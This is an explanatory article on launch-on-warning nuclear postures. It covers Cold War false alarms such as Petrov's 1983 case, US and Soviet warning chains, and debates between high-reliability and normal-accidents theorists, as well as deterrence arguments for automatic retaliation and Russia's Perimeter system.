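# Human override of nuclear false alarms under launch-on-warning postures

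## Launch on warning and the people inside it

Launch on warning is a nuclear posture in which a state can fire its missiles on sensor reports of an incoming attack, before any warhead lands. The United States has had this option since the 1970s, and Russia's published doctrine leaves room for one. The posture protects missiles that an attacker would otherwise destroy in the ground, but it makes the decision to launch depend on satellites, radars and computers that have repeatedly produced false alarms. No state has launched missiles in response to one. Analysts disagree about how much of the credit belongs to individuals who doubted the warnings.

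A few false alarms dominate the argument about human override. On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, NORAD computers sent other American command posts false reports of Soviet missile attacks. NORAD is the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack on North America. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported missile launches from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a scientific rocket fired from Norway, and accounts differ on how far up the chain of command the alarm went.

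### Why fire before being hit

Much of what outsiders know about the American side comes from the historian William Burr, whose *Launch on Warning* (2001) collected declassified papers on US capabilities between 1959 and 1979. The National Security Archive (2019), the non-governmental research group that published the collection, later added papers from the Carter and Reagan years.

The papers start from the fact that the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, sat in a fixed silo. By 1971 officials on an interagency committee chaired by Henry Kissinger broadly agreed that Soviet missiles would eventually be able to destroy those silos, though the Defense Department expected the threat by the mid-1970s and the intelligence agencies some years later. But an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Analysts at the defence contractor McDonnell Douglas argued that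 if the Minutemen were launched within that time, the attacker's accuracy would not matter, because its warheads would hit empty silos.

Command posts are also vulnerable and could be hit sooner. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) noted in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Armed Services Committee, that submarine-launched missiles have a shorter flight and could destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts. A president who waits may lose both missiles and the means of ordering the remaining ones to fire.

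In 1970, Paul Nitze, a veteran official on the US arms control delegation, listed three ways to deal with the vulnerability of missile silos: acquire the ability to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or abandon land-based missiles and move the deterrent to sea. He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but that Washington might be forced into it. A witness recalled Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense in the early 1960s, saying that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required a force of 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Some officials doubted that vulnerable silos mattered much, because missiles on submarines would survive and could still threaten Soviet cities.

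The strongest technical objection to launch on warning is that a ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be called back. For that reason, a planning board of the National Security Council judged around 1960 that it was essential never to fire one on a false warning. But planners at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992, concluded in 1968 that firing on warning was the best military answer to one particular threat. In that scenario, Soviet submarines would detonate warheads above the silos to keep the Minuteman missiles from launching. The planners also recorded that firing on warning was politically unacceptable.

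Deterrence turned out to be the more persuasive case. Harold Brown, then a member of the arms control delegation, argued in the early 1970s that just having the capability would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. This argument works even if no president would ever use the option, as long as Moscow cannot be sure of that. But the bluff needs real equipment and real drills. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 who later became the posture's most persistent critic, recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times.

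As Secretary of Defense under Carter, Brown backed including a version of launch on warning in the US nuclear war plan. William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, argued unsuccessfully in 1979 that it should be removed. He wrote that the sensors were not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack, that the American missiles would hit empty silos, and that their explosions could wreck any US missiles that followed. Another critique from inside the Carter administration was that policy should never make it necessary for a president to decide to retaliate within minutes, even though a president could do so. Under Reagan, a presidential directive stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but would leave Soviet planners uncertain about what it might do.

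### One attack, three postures

Suppose a country launches 200 missiles at an opponent's silos at noon. The first warheads are due at 12.30 and the rest over the following minutes, since an attack that large never lands all at once.

Under launch on warning, the opponent's leader can order a launch at 12.20 based on sensor data, and the silos are empty by the time the first warhead falls. Under launch under attack, in the Soviet sense of that term, the leader waits until instruments detect the first detonations at 12.30 and then fires the missiles that the attack has not yet reached. Under the third posture, retaliation after absorbing an attack (also called deep second strike), the leader waits until the attack is over and then retaliates, perhaps at one o'clock or perhaps the next day, with the surviving submarines at sea, mobile launchers and silos.

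If the screens show 200 missiles on the same timeline but there are none, a leader who trusts the screens starts a nuclear war at 12.20 under launch on warning. Under the other two postures, 12.30 passes without a detonation, so there is no launch. A false alarm could still do harm by setting off preparations that the other side might notice and misread, but it could not by itself produce the detonations that the procedure requires. This is why assessments of past false alarms depend so much on which posture a country actually had at the time, and why Soviet practice in 1983 is still in dispute.

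The terminology is inconsistent. During the Cold War, the National Security Archive notes, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined launch on warning and launch under attack identically, as firing after sensors detect an attack but before any warhead lands. According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept a separate meaning for "launch under attack", for cases in which commanders acting on authority delegated in advance had to wait for confirmation of an attack. In 1975, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, proposed a third variant, "launch under attack assessment", which required better evidence than satellites could give. They left open whether that evidence had to include confirmed explosions on American soil. An American official who writes "launch under attack" therefore usually means launch on warning, while a Soviet officer of the 1980s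 meant a slower response.

### From the satellite to the president

Hart and Goldwater described the American warning chain as it stood in 1980. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rising missile's motor, and computers compared its signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of documents on the 1979 and 1980 alarms, gives the time remaining at this point as 25 to 30 minutes for a land-based missile. Other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signatures, and a satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch will inevitably report some of these other sources too.

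The satellite data go straight to four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. If the data look threatening or odd, the duty officers at the four posts hold a missile display conference, the lowest of three levels of emergency call. Most of these conferences are routine. The commander of NORAD can end the process at this stage by judging that the evidence shows no threat.

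Radar provides a second check after the satellites. Coastal radars detect missiles from submarines within minutes of launch. Missiles from Soviet silos take longer to come into view of the north-facing radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which give about 15 minutes' notice. A satellite detects the heat of a missile's motor, while radar tracks a solid object, so whatever causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other. In 1960 the radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack; those echoes should not have registered on an infrared satellite. Engineers call this cross-check between two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology". The McDonnell Douglas analysts rated the chance of matching false alarms from two such systems as "infinitesimal".

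That estimate covers the sensors but not the computers and cables behind them. In 1980 only the satellites and the main coastal radars fed all four command posts directly. Every other radar reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results. A single fault in NORAD's equipment could therefore mislead several posts that were supposed to be checking one another, which is called a common-mode failure. Officers guarded against this by comparing NORAD's messages with the direct feeds, where they had them. This check takes time, because the northern radars cannot detect a land-based missile during the first half of its flight, and a lack of detections during that period is not evidence that the alarm is false.

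If the NORAD commander sees a possible threat, the threat assessment conference begins as the second level. It brings in people senior to the duty officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They work out the nature of the threat and order first steps to help the forces survive, such as readying the airborne command posts. SAC's commander could already order bomber crews to start their engines on his own authority. All of these steps are reversible, and the conference closes if the NORAD commander reports that there is no threat. Hart and Goldwater gave no set time for the conference, but in a land-based attack it would have to begin with roughly 15 to 25 minutes left to allow any time for the next stage.

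The third level, the missile attack conference, adds all remaining senior officials, including the president. As of October 1980, nobody had convened one. At this point only the president can order a launch, and he can prevent one by not giving the order. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, understood that a president would have between three and seven minutes to decide.

Estimates of how long it took to transmit and carry out a launch order vary considerably. RAND calculated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. McDonnell Douglas allowed four minutes to decode and transmit the command and eleven for the crews to receive, authenticate and execute it. Blair, who had served on a launch crew, called the eleven-minute figure out of date and said that launching took at most three.

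The difference affects how much radar evidence the president has when deciding. In a 30-minute flight, RAND's figure means the president must decide by about minute 23. The northern radars report at about minute 15, which leaves some eight minutes when both satellite and radar evidence are available and the president can still decide not to launch. On McDonnell Douglas's figures, the deadline is minute 15 itself, so the president would be deciding on satellite data just as the radars began to detect anything. Neither timetable works for a missile fired from a submarine off the coast. One radar system of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of such a launch, about as long as the president was supposed to have for the decision alone.

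It is doubtful that anyone could be sure of an attack in that time. In 1970, after successful tests of the new satellites, an official panel on the Defense Department reported that possibly no president could be certain an attack was in progress without confirmation of nuclear detonations. Taken at face value, that finding supports one of the slower postures, but the government kept the faster option and tried to get better evidence of an attack.

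Hart and Goldwater also wanted the people who decide whether an attack is happening to be separate from those who decide how to respond. They admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally, though nobody they interviewed disagreed. They reasoned that both judgments would be made under extreme pressure and would depend on different considerations. An officer whose bombers are at risk on the runway has a reason to believe the warning early.

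### Three things that "override" can mean

People who write about false alarms often say that a human overrode the machine. The phrase covers at least three acts, by different people at different points in the chain.

An officer may disbelieve a warning. This is a judgment about evidence, and it is the most common of the three, since duty officers make it whenever they distinguish a harmless heat source from a missile. It need not change anything outside the room, because an officer who thinks an alarm is false can still report it upwards with that opinion attached.

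Someone may also decline to pass a warning up. This takes more discretion and has more effect, because the people above cannot mistakenly act on a warning they never receive. The size of the effect depends on how warnings are routed. In the American system of 1980, one officer at NORAD could not have suppressed a satellite report by staying silent, because three other command posts also displayed it. A report from one of the northern radars reached those posts only through NORAD, so an officer there might have been able to suppress it.

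The last of the three acts is refusing to order a launch. In the United States that decision belongs to the president. No missile attack conference had met by late 1980, so Carter was not formally asked to make it during the 1979 alarm or the June 1980 alarms. Refusing is the only one of the three acts that requires no action. A launch requires an order, so a president who hesitates, cannot be found, or asks for another minute has in practice refused.

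Disbelief at the bottom of the chain of command averts a war only if everyone higher up would have believed the alarm and then chosen to fire, whereas a refusal to fire at the top would not depend on those assumptions.

### The postures in 2026

The fullest recent official statement of the American position is the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024). It says that the country can launch while a nuclear attack is under way but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response, and it directs planners to keep reducing any pressure to launch under attack. This is almost the same position Reagan stated. The means of launching promptly also remain, because the report keeps land-based missiles on day-to-day alert.

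The report reaffirms the president's sole authority to order nuclear use. Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, noted that Biden had changed neither the requirements nor the procedure for authorising a launch. The report also promises a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning chain as well as the launch order. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing early-warning systems as already semi-automated and asks how much more of their processing AI should take on.

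According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon plans to put more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes in forthcoming guidance, and may put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. The second change could weaken one old reason for launching quickly, since Cold War planners wanted prompt launch partly to hit Soviet bases and missile sites in time.

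Russia's text is more direct. Its decree on nuclear deterrence, adopted in November 2024, lists the conditions that make nuclear use possible, and the first is "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies (Russian Federation, 2024). The use of nuclear weapons against Russian territory is a separate condition, so the first does not require a detonation and is launch on warning as defined above. The decree permits nuclear use in this case but does not require it. The president decides, and the decree does not specify what makes data reliable.

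Vladimir Putin had described much the same thing under the other name in October 2018, when Radio Farda quoted him as saying: "Our concept is a launch under attack." A fuller translation by MEMRI (2018), a US-based translation service, has him explaining that the warning system detects a launch, tracks the trajectory and locates where the warhead will fall, and that Russia would strike back while the missiles were still flying towards it. The National Security Archive takes these remarks as a strong sign that Russia would launch on warning, but cautions that the Soviet strategy behind the present posture remains largely undocumented. The sensors have also been changing. RIA Novosti's *В ВКС создали систему контроля ракетоопасных направлений* (2026), a Russian state news agency item from October, announced a combined system of satellites and radars that watches the directions from which missiles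 might come.

Much less information is available about China. The Pentagon's 2024 report says only that Beijing's lack of transparency and its military assertiveness raise questions about its nuclear strategy and doctrine. China's forces are easier to count. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it has about 600 warheads, with more in production, and describe a submarine missile test in July 2026 that covered more than 7,200 kilometres. Neither the warhead estimate nor the test shows whether Chinese commanders would fire on warning or wait. That question matters more than it did a few years ago because New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and because Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) now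 counts three nuclear "peers" instead of two.

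## Three readings of the false alarms

Accounts of the false alarms differ over why none of them led to a launch. Advocacy groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists credit individuals who went against procedure. American officials of the time credited a system with several layers, including people, and the Russian nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig makes a related argument about the Soviet system. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, attributed much of the record to luck and thought the organisations themselves were a source of danger. Bruce Blair blamed the launch-on-warning posture.

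### The officer who broke with procedure

The case for individual judgment rests mostly on Petrov. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), accepts that several things normally have to go wrong before a nuclear weapon is launched by mistake, and that in most past incidents only one or two did. But a mistaken launch can sometimes require far fewer failures. In September 1983 sunlight reflected from clouds fooled the Soviet satellites, and the equipment passed every check the crew had time to make, so the judgment fell to Petrov, the duty officer. If he had followed procedure, the group argues, he would have recommended launching Soviet missiles, and with someone else on shift the night "could have ended very differently".

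The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, tells the story the same way in *The Man Who Saved the World*. In its account, Petrov has a gut feeling that something is off, pauses "despite protocol and pressure to act quickly", and by doing so may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. The Arms Control Association cites Petrov's later account, in which he defied standard protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow because he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles.

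Petrov's doubt could have averted a war only if his superiors would otherwise have believed the alarm and fired. Blair thought they would have. The encyclopaedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes Blair as saying that top leaders who were told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes "would make a decision to retaliate". If he was right, any doubt had to come from the bottom of the chain of command, because nobody higher up would have had time to question the alarm.

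The word "procedure" is the weak point because the Union of Concerned Scientists describes Petrov's duty in two ways. In one passage he was supposed to recommend a launch, and in another he was supposed to report an incoming attack. Reporting is the more plausible duty for a lieutenant colonel at a satellite control centre. If that was his duty, the decision was left to his superiors, and the case depends almost entirely on what they would have done.

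### People as one layer of a system

Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, drew a much more reassuring lesson from the November 1979 alarm. In a memo to Carter, included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), he wrote that "the systems worked as designed" and that the design put human judgment "in a position to override computer mistakes". Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had spotted anomalies within a minute. In Brown's account, they were doing their job, not defying a machine, when they checked a doubtful display against satellites and radars that showed nothing.

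Hart and Goldwater reached the same verdict on June 1980. They wrote that "the total system worked properly" because the human part caught the false information that the electronic part produced. Their figures show how much the lower levels filtered out. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, but only four threat assessment conferences. People had also caught earlier false alarms. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven since 1960, and that the NORAD commander had reported "no" confidence in the warning each time.

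Organisation theorists call the general version of this view high-reliability theory. It holds that an organisation can run a dangerous technology almost without accidents if it meets certain conditions. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists these conditions, including leaders who put safety first, redundant channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a danger, and learning from near misses.

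The Soviet version of the argument depends less on the warning system than on the posture. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) calls the decision not to rely on launch on warning perhaps the most important protection the Soviet Union had. The 1983 alarm apparently went up the chain automatically, through the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff. If everyone there had believed it, the leadership could have issued a preliminary command, which readies the forces to receive a launch order but launches nothing. The leaders would then have waited for detonations. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. He still thinks Petrov showed courage, because the Soviet military was fiercely proud of its computerised warning system.

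Soviet officers had a lot of experience disbelieving alerts. In the mid-1970s, Podvig recounts, a malfunction sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. This generated a false warning of an attack from China, which reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command post then cancelled it, about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

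These stories make Petrov look less exceptional, since nearly thirty command centres had once disregarded an order that looked wrong. They also show that operators doubted the equipment because it was unreliable, so better equipment might have made them more trusting. Brown worried about the opposite mistake, and told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

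The American officials claimed more than they could support. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) conceded that the automated parts of the system would occasionally mislead people, but he was confident that the human safeguards would catch every false alert. A few successes cannot show that the safeguards will always work. After the alarm of 3 June, technicians installed a software fix to catch a repeat of the same error, but it failed to do so on 6 June. At the time, Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

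### Luck and calm times

In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, David Wright (2015) partly credits the low tension between Washington and Moscow in November 1979, which made officers doubt the warning from the start. Within months the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. A communications breakdown that morning, or an unrelated missile launch on radar, would also have removed some of the evidence that reassured them.

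Some of the helpful circumstances had nothing to do with the warning system. When the moon set off a false warning of a missile attack at the Greenland radar in 1960, one reason to doubt the warning was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Political calm cannot explain every case, though. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely even in the autumn of 1983, one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. Luck is also hard to test as an explanation, because any accident that did not happen can be attributed to it. Anyone who credits luck needs to explain why the system should be expected to fail.

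### Sagan's argument

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses declassified archives to reconstruct close calls with American nuclear weapons. According to teaching notes on the book from UNESP, a Brazilian university, he began the research believing that a serious accident was unlikely and that redundancy gave adequate protection, but he changed his mind. He tested high-reliability theory against a rival, the "normal accidents" theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

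In Perrow's theory, a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that no one foresaw, however careful its staff. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that there is little time to work out what is happening. Nuclear warning and command systems have both properties, and launch on warning tightens the coupling because it requires a decision before the warheads land.

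The Union of Concerned Scientists, citing Sagan's book, describes an incident from the Cuban missile crisis that shows the kind of interaction he had in mind. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a nuclear attack, with impact expected near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that should have covered the area were not operating, and the facility that would normally have told the operators about the satellite was busy with other work because of the crisis. None of these facts was alarming on its own. NORAD found out that the report was false when the expected time of impact passed without an explosion, but launch on warning requires a decision before then.

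Sagan's second premise is that backups and cross-checks, the usual engineering answer, make the system more complicated and can bring faults of their own. In November 1961, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, SAC lost contact with the Greenland radar, and when an officer tried to telephone NORAD, that line was dead too. Because the two lines were supposed to be independent, a chance failure of both seemed so unlikely that the outage looked like an attack, and SAC ordered its whole alert force to prepare for take-off. The cause was the failure of a single telephone switch in Colorado. The telephone company had assured the government that it had provided redundant circuits, but it had not.

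The June 1980 alarms fit even better, because they came out of a safety check. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to confirm that its lines were open. The message was laid out like an attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, and a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. Extra checks can also make people watch less carefully, because they know that others are watching too. Sagan later argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites might reduce security.

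Redundancy also helped resolve these incidents. In 1961, a bomber circling over Greenland made contact with the radar station, which ended the alarm. In 1980, direct feeds from the sensors exposed the error. The premise therefore holds in a modest form. Backups cause some false alarms and help catch others, so adding one does not necessarily make the system safer.

Sagan's third premise is that organisations learn little from near misses. The UNESP notes list the reasons he was more pessimistic than Perrow: the "dark side" of discipline, conflicts of interest, constraints on learning, and the difficulty of measuring safety. Members of a strict military unit may hide its mistakes out of loyalty, and an officer whose career depends on a clean record has reason to describe a near miss as proof that the safeguards work. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained after the 1979 alarm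 that he was disturbed by "complacency" about false alerts.

Good evidence supports this premise. The New Jersey operators mistook a test for an attack in 1962, and NORAD made the same mistake in 1979. Brown then assured Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. This safeguard covered only the test computer, and seven months later a failed chip caused another false alarm.

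There is also evidence against this reading. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that NORAD had built a separate site for testing software and changed the format of its line-check messages, which should prevent a repeat of June 1980. But according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), the system still used incompatible computers, and its central command centre was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply. NORAD evidently could learn from faults it had suffered, but Sagan was concerned with faults that had not happened yet.

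If the premises hold, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Sagan pointed out that nuclear weapons had existed for only about fifty years and in few countries. Even if the chance of an accidental nuclear war were as high as 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through fifty years without one would be about 60 per cent (0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times). The argument does not provide an estimate of the true risk. Podvig, who finds the Soviet alarms much less worrying, accepts much of the argument. He writes that nuclear command appears susceptible to normal accidents and that secrecy limits what its organisations can learn.

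### Blair and the pressure to launch

Sagan thought the military had been given contradictory tasks. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he borrows Peter Feaver's term for the problem, "always/never". The forces must always be able to fire at a moment's notice, but must never fire by accident or without authority. Commanders, Sagan wrote, "have been asked to do the impossible". Blair complained that readiness to fire had taken priority over preventing accidental or unauthorized launches.

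In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that because the command system was vulnerable, planners at SAC made launch on warning essential to destroying the most important Soviet targets. They relied on it so heavily that, in Blair's view, presidents effectively lost the ability to wait. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who said that the planners' construct "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". A president could still prevent a launch by doing nothing, but on Butler's account everything in the procedure favors launching.

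Blair also gave an example of the military forgoing a safeguard to keep missiles ready to launch. In the 1990s, Pentagon investigators found that hackers could take over a radio transmitter that sent launch orders to submarines. The Navy changed its rules so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. Minuteman missile crews got no such rule, because in a surprise attack their missiles might have been destroyed during the delay.

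That example concerns forged orders, but the same reasoning applies to false alarms, because any pause that lets people doubt a warning also reduces the time available to launch the missiles before they are destroyed. Blair went further and argued that safeguards "degenerated in a crisis". We can't test that claim against the alarms of 1979 and 1980, because they happened in peacetime and officers dismissed them within minutes.

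### What the dispute turns on

The disagreement is partly about values or temperament, but much of it is about facts, including how much the people on duty knew. Hart and Goldwater found that officers in June 1980 had three reasons to disbelieve the warning: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. With that much evidence, the officers needed competence more than bravery to disbelieve it. Petrov had less evidence. He lacked visual confirmation and thought the reported attack was too small to be real, but his crew could find no malfunction, and he called the alarm false before he could be sure.

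What the rules required also matters. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. After that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first. Under the old rule, crews started their aircraft engines, but nobody came to the point of launching a missile, so no American officer had an order to retaliate that he could have defied. Petrov's orders are harder to establish. Podvig describes the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as virtually nonexistent, and most of what outsiders know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. If the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, as Podvig believes, then Petrov cannot have kept it from Moscow, and his contribution was an opinion attached to it.

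The hardest question is what would have happened if these people had judged otherwise. Accounts of what did happen also conflict. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that in 1979 missile crews went to their highest alert and bombers prepared for take-off, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had received any order to raise their alert. For 1983, the answer depends on whether the Soviet leadership would have launched on warning. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Strategic Command and Control*, describes the whole Soviet command system as built on launch on warning, and Blair agreed. Podvig says the leadership would have waited for explosions before launching. Chatham House, a London research institute, takes a middle position, that Petrov's report prevented a possible preliminary command.

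If Podvig is right, Petrov's judgment was correct but probably not decisive. Podvig's argument is about 1983, though, and may not apply today. He acknowledges that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning, and that every false alarm would become more dangerous if Russia adopted that posture.

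## The case for automatic retaliation

One argument from deterrence theory is that a country could be safer if its leaders had no choice about whether to retaliate. An attacker who thinks they might choose not to has less to fear, so keeping that choice may make an attack more likely. Most accounts of the false alarms instead treat an officer's freedom to doubt a warning as a safeguard, even where they disagree about how much it achieved.

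### A threat that nobody wants to carry out

States threaten nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack, so by the time anyone has to carry out the threat, it has already failed. Firing back will not save the cities already destroyed, and it may bring further strikes on the survivors. Some leaders would fire anyway, from anger or because they had promised to. But an attacker who expects a leader to see no point in retaliating may risk attacking.

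Some invented numbers show the logic. Peace counts as zero for both sides, and negative numbers are losses.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −100 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −100 | −110 |

If the defender's leader decides after the attack whether to retaliate, holding fire yields −100 and retaliating yields −110, so the leader holds fire. The attacker can work this out beforehand, expects to gain 10, and attacks. If a machine will retaliate whatever the leader wants, the attacker would lose 100 by attacking and so doesn't attack. Removing the leader's choice therefore leaves the defender with 0 instead of −100.

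The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of reasoning central to the theory of nuclear strategy in the 1960s. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) retells his illustration from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schelling also described a weaker threat that "leaves something to chance". A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that raise the risk of one, and the other side may back down to avoid that risk.

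The table also shows why the argument may not matter much in ordinary times. If *p* is the probability of retaliation, the attacker's expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, which is a loss whenever *p* is above one in eleven, about 9 per cent. The chance that human leaders would retaliate is probably higher than that. Brzezinski was convinced during the 1979 false alarm that the United States had to hit back, according to a memoir by Robert Gates that the National Security Archive quotes.

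In a crisis, deterrence requires a higher chance of retaliation. Suppose the attacker thinks war is coming anyway and values waiting at −50 instead of 0. Striking first now looks better whenever 10 − 110*p* is above −50, or when the chance of retaliation is below about 55 per cent. A defender whose leaders and communications could all be destroyed in the first few minutes may not be able to promise a chance that high, however determined those leaders are. Soviet planners worried more about whether they would be able to retaliate than about whether anyone would be willing to.

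### Perimeter

In the 1970s Soviet planners feared a "decapitation strike", which would kill the political leadership and the General Staff and cut their links to the missile units. American presidents had prepared for the same danger by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, as Blair recounts, but Moscow strongly opposed delegating such authority in advance. The Soviet response included a system called Perimeter, usually known in the West as Dead Hand. The exiled Kremlin critic Khodorkovsky (2026) writes in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* that it entered service in January 1985.

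In the wider command system described in Podvig's *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), the leadership can issue the preliminary command when the early-warning system detects an attack. Command posts then wait for a launch order. They can issue the order themselves if they lose contact with the leadership and have positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear detonations on Soviet territory. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for detecting such detonations.

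At that point the decision passes to a few officers in a deep bunker. If they order a launch, command rockets carrying radio equipment in place of warheads take off and broadcast the launch order as they fly over the country. Missiles in surviving silos fire when they receive it, without any action by their crews. Later versions can also reach mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. Blair describes six American Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried transmitters for the same purpose as the Soviet rockets, although their crews would have fired them only after receiving a launch order.

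Podvig thinks "Dead Hand" is a poor name for Perimeter, because Perimeter is only one of many channels for sending a launch order. He thinks the name better fits the whole arrangement that lets an order go out after the leadership has died.

Sources differ on whether a person has always made the final decision to retaliate. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command and was Blair's source, said that the officers in the bunker did, but Blair wrote in 2014 of an apparatus that "automated retaliation". The best documentary evidence is a 1985 memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defence industry department. He complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention, which implies that nobody had adopted it. Even under that proposal, the leadership would have switched on the automatic mode only when war seemed imminent.

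In September 2026, the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Russian Dossier Center reported on a bunker under Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises their findings: at least 24 underground chambers, about 20,000 tonnes of steel, and a Russian colonel's statement that the site went on combat duty in 2023. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop Perimeter, wrote that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. A person still decides whether to retaliate in the automated mode, but the automatic mode requires no further human decision once the leadership has switched it on.

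Podvig rejects the idea that Russia has revived the system, since nobody ever switched it off. He adds that it could already run automatically in the 1980s. Twenty years earlier, in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), he had written that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". The two statements are compatible if the automatic mode belongs to the command posts and not to the rockets. In that case, whether Perimeter counts as automatic depends on which parts a writer includes in it. The National Security Archive notes that only declassification by Russia can clarify how the system developed.

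Podvig also doubts that the last human step matters much. In his view, an officer inside a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on adds little that a wire wouldn't. He worries more about automation earlier in the process, when people assess the warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command. Khodorkovsky considers the difference between the officer and a wire enormous, because an officer can hesitate and check the information again. Podvig is probably closer to the truth about the bunker, because by then the leadership is silent, the sensors are indicating explosions, and a crew underground has few independent ways of checking either. Still, an officer who can refuse could prevent a mistaken launch if the sensors are wrong.

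### A reason to wait

A better argument for Perimeter than deterrence is that it gives a leader more time to decide. In the earlier example of 200 missiles launched at noon, a leader who waits past 12.20 risks losing both the silo missiles and the ability to order any retaliation. A reliable backup removes the second risk. The leader can wait until 12.30 to find out whether the alarm is false, because surviving officers can still send the order if the attack is real.

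Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, both interviewed by the journalist Thompson, said the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to deter the Soviet Union's own leaders from launching too soon. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," Yarynich says in Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). Zheleznyakov, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads".

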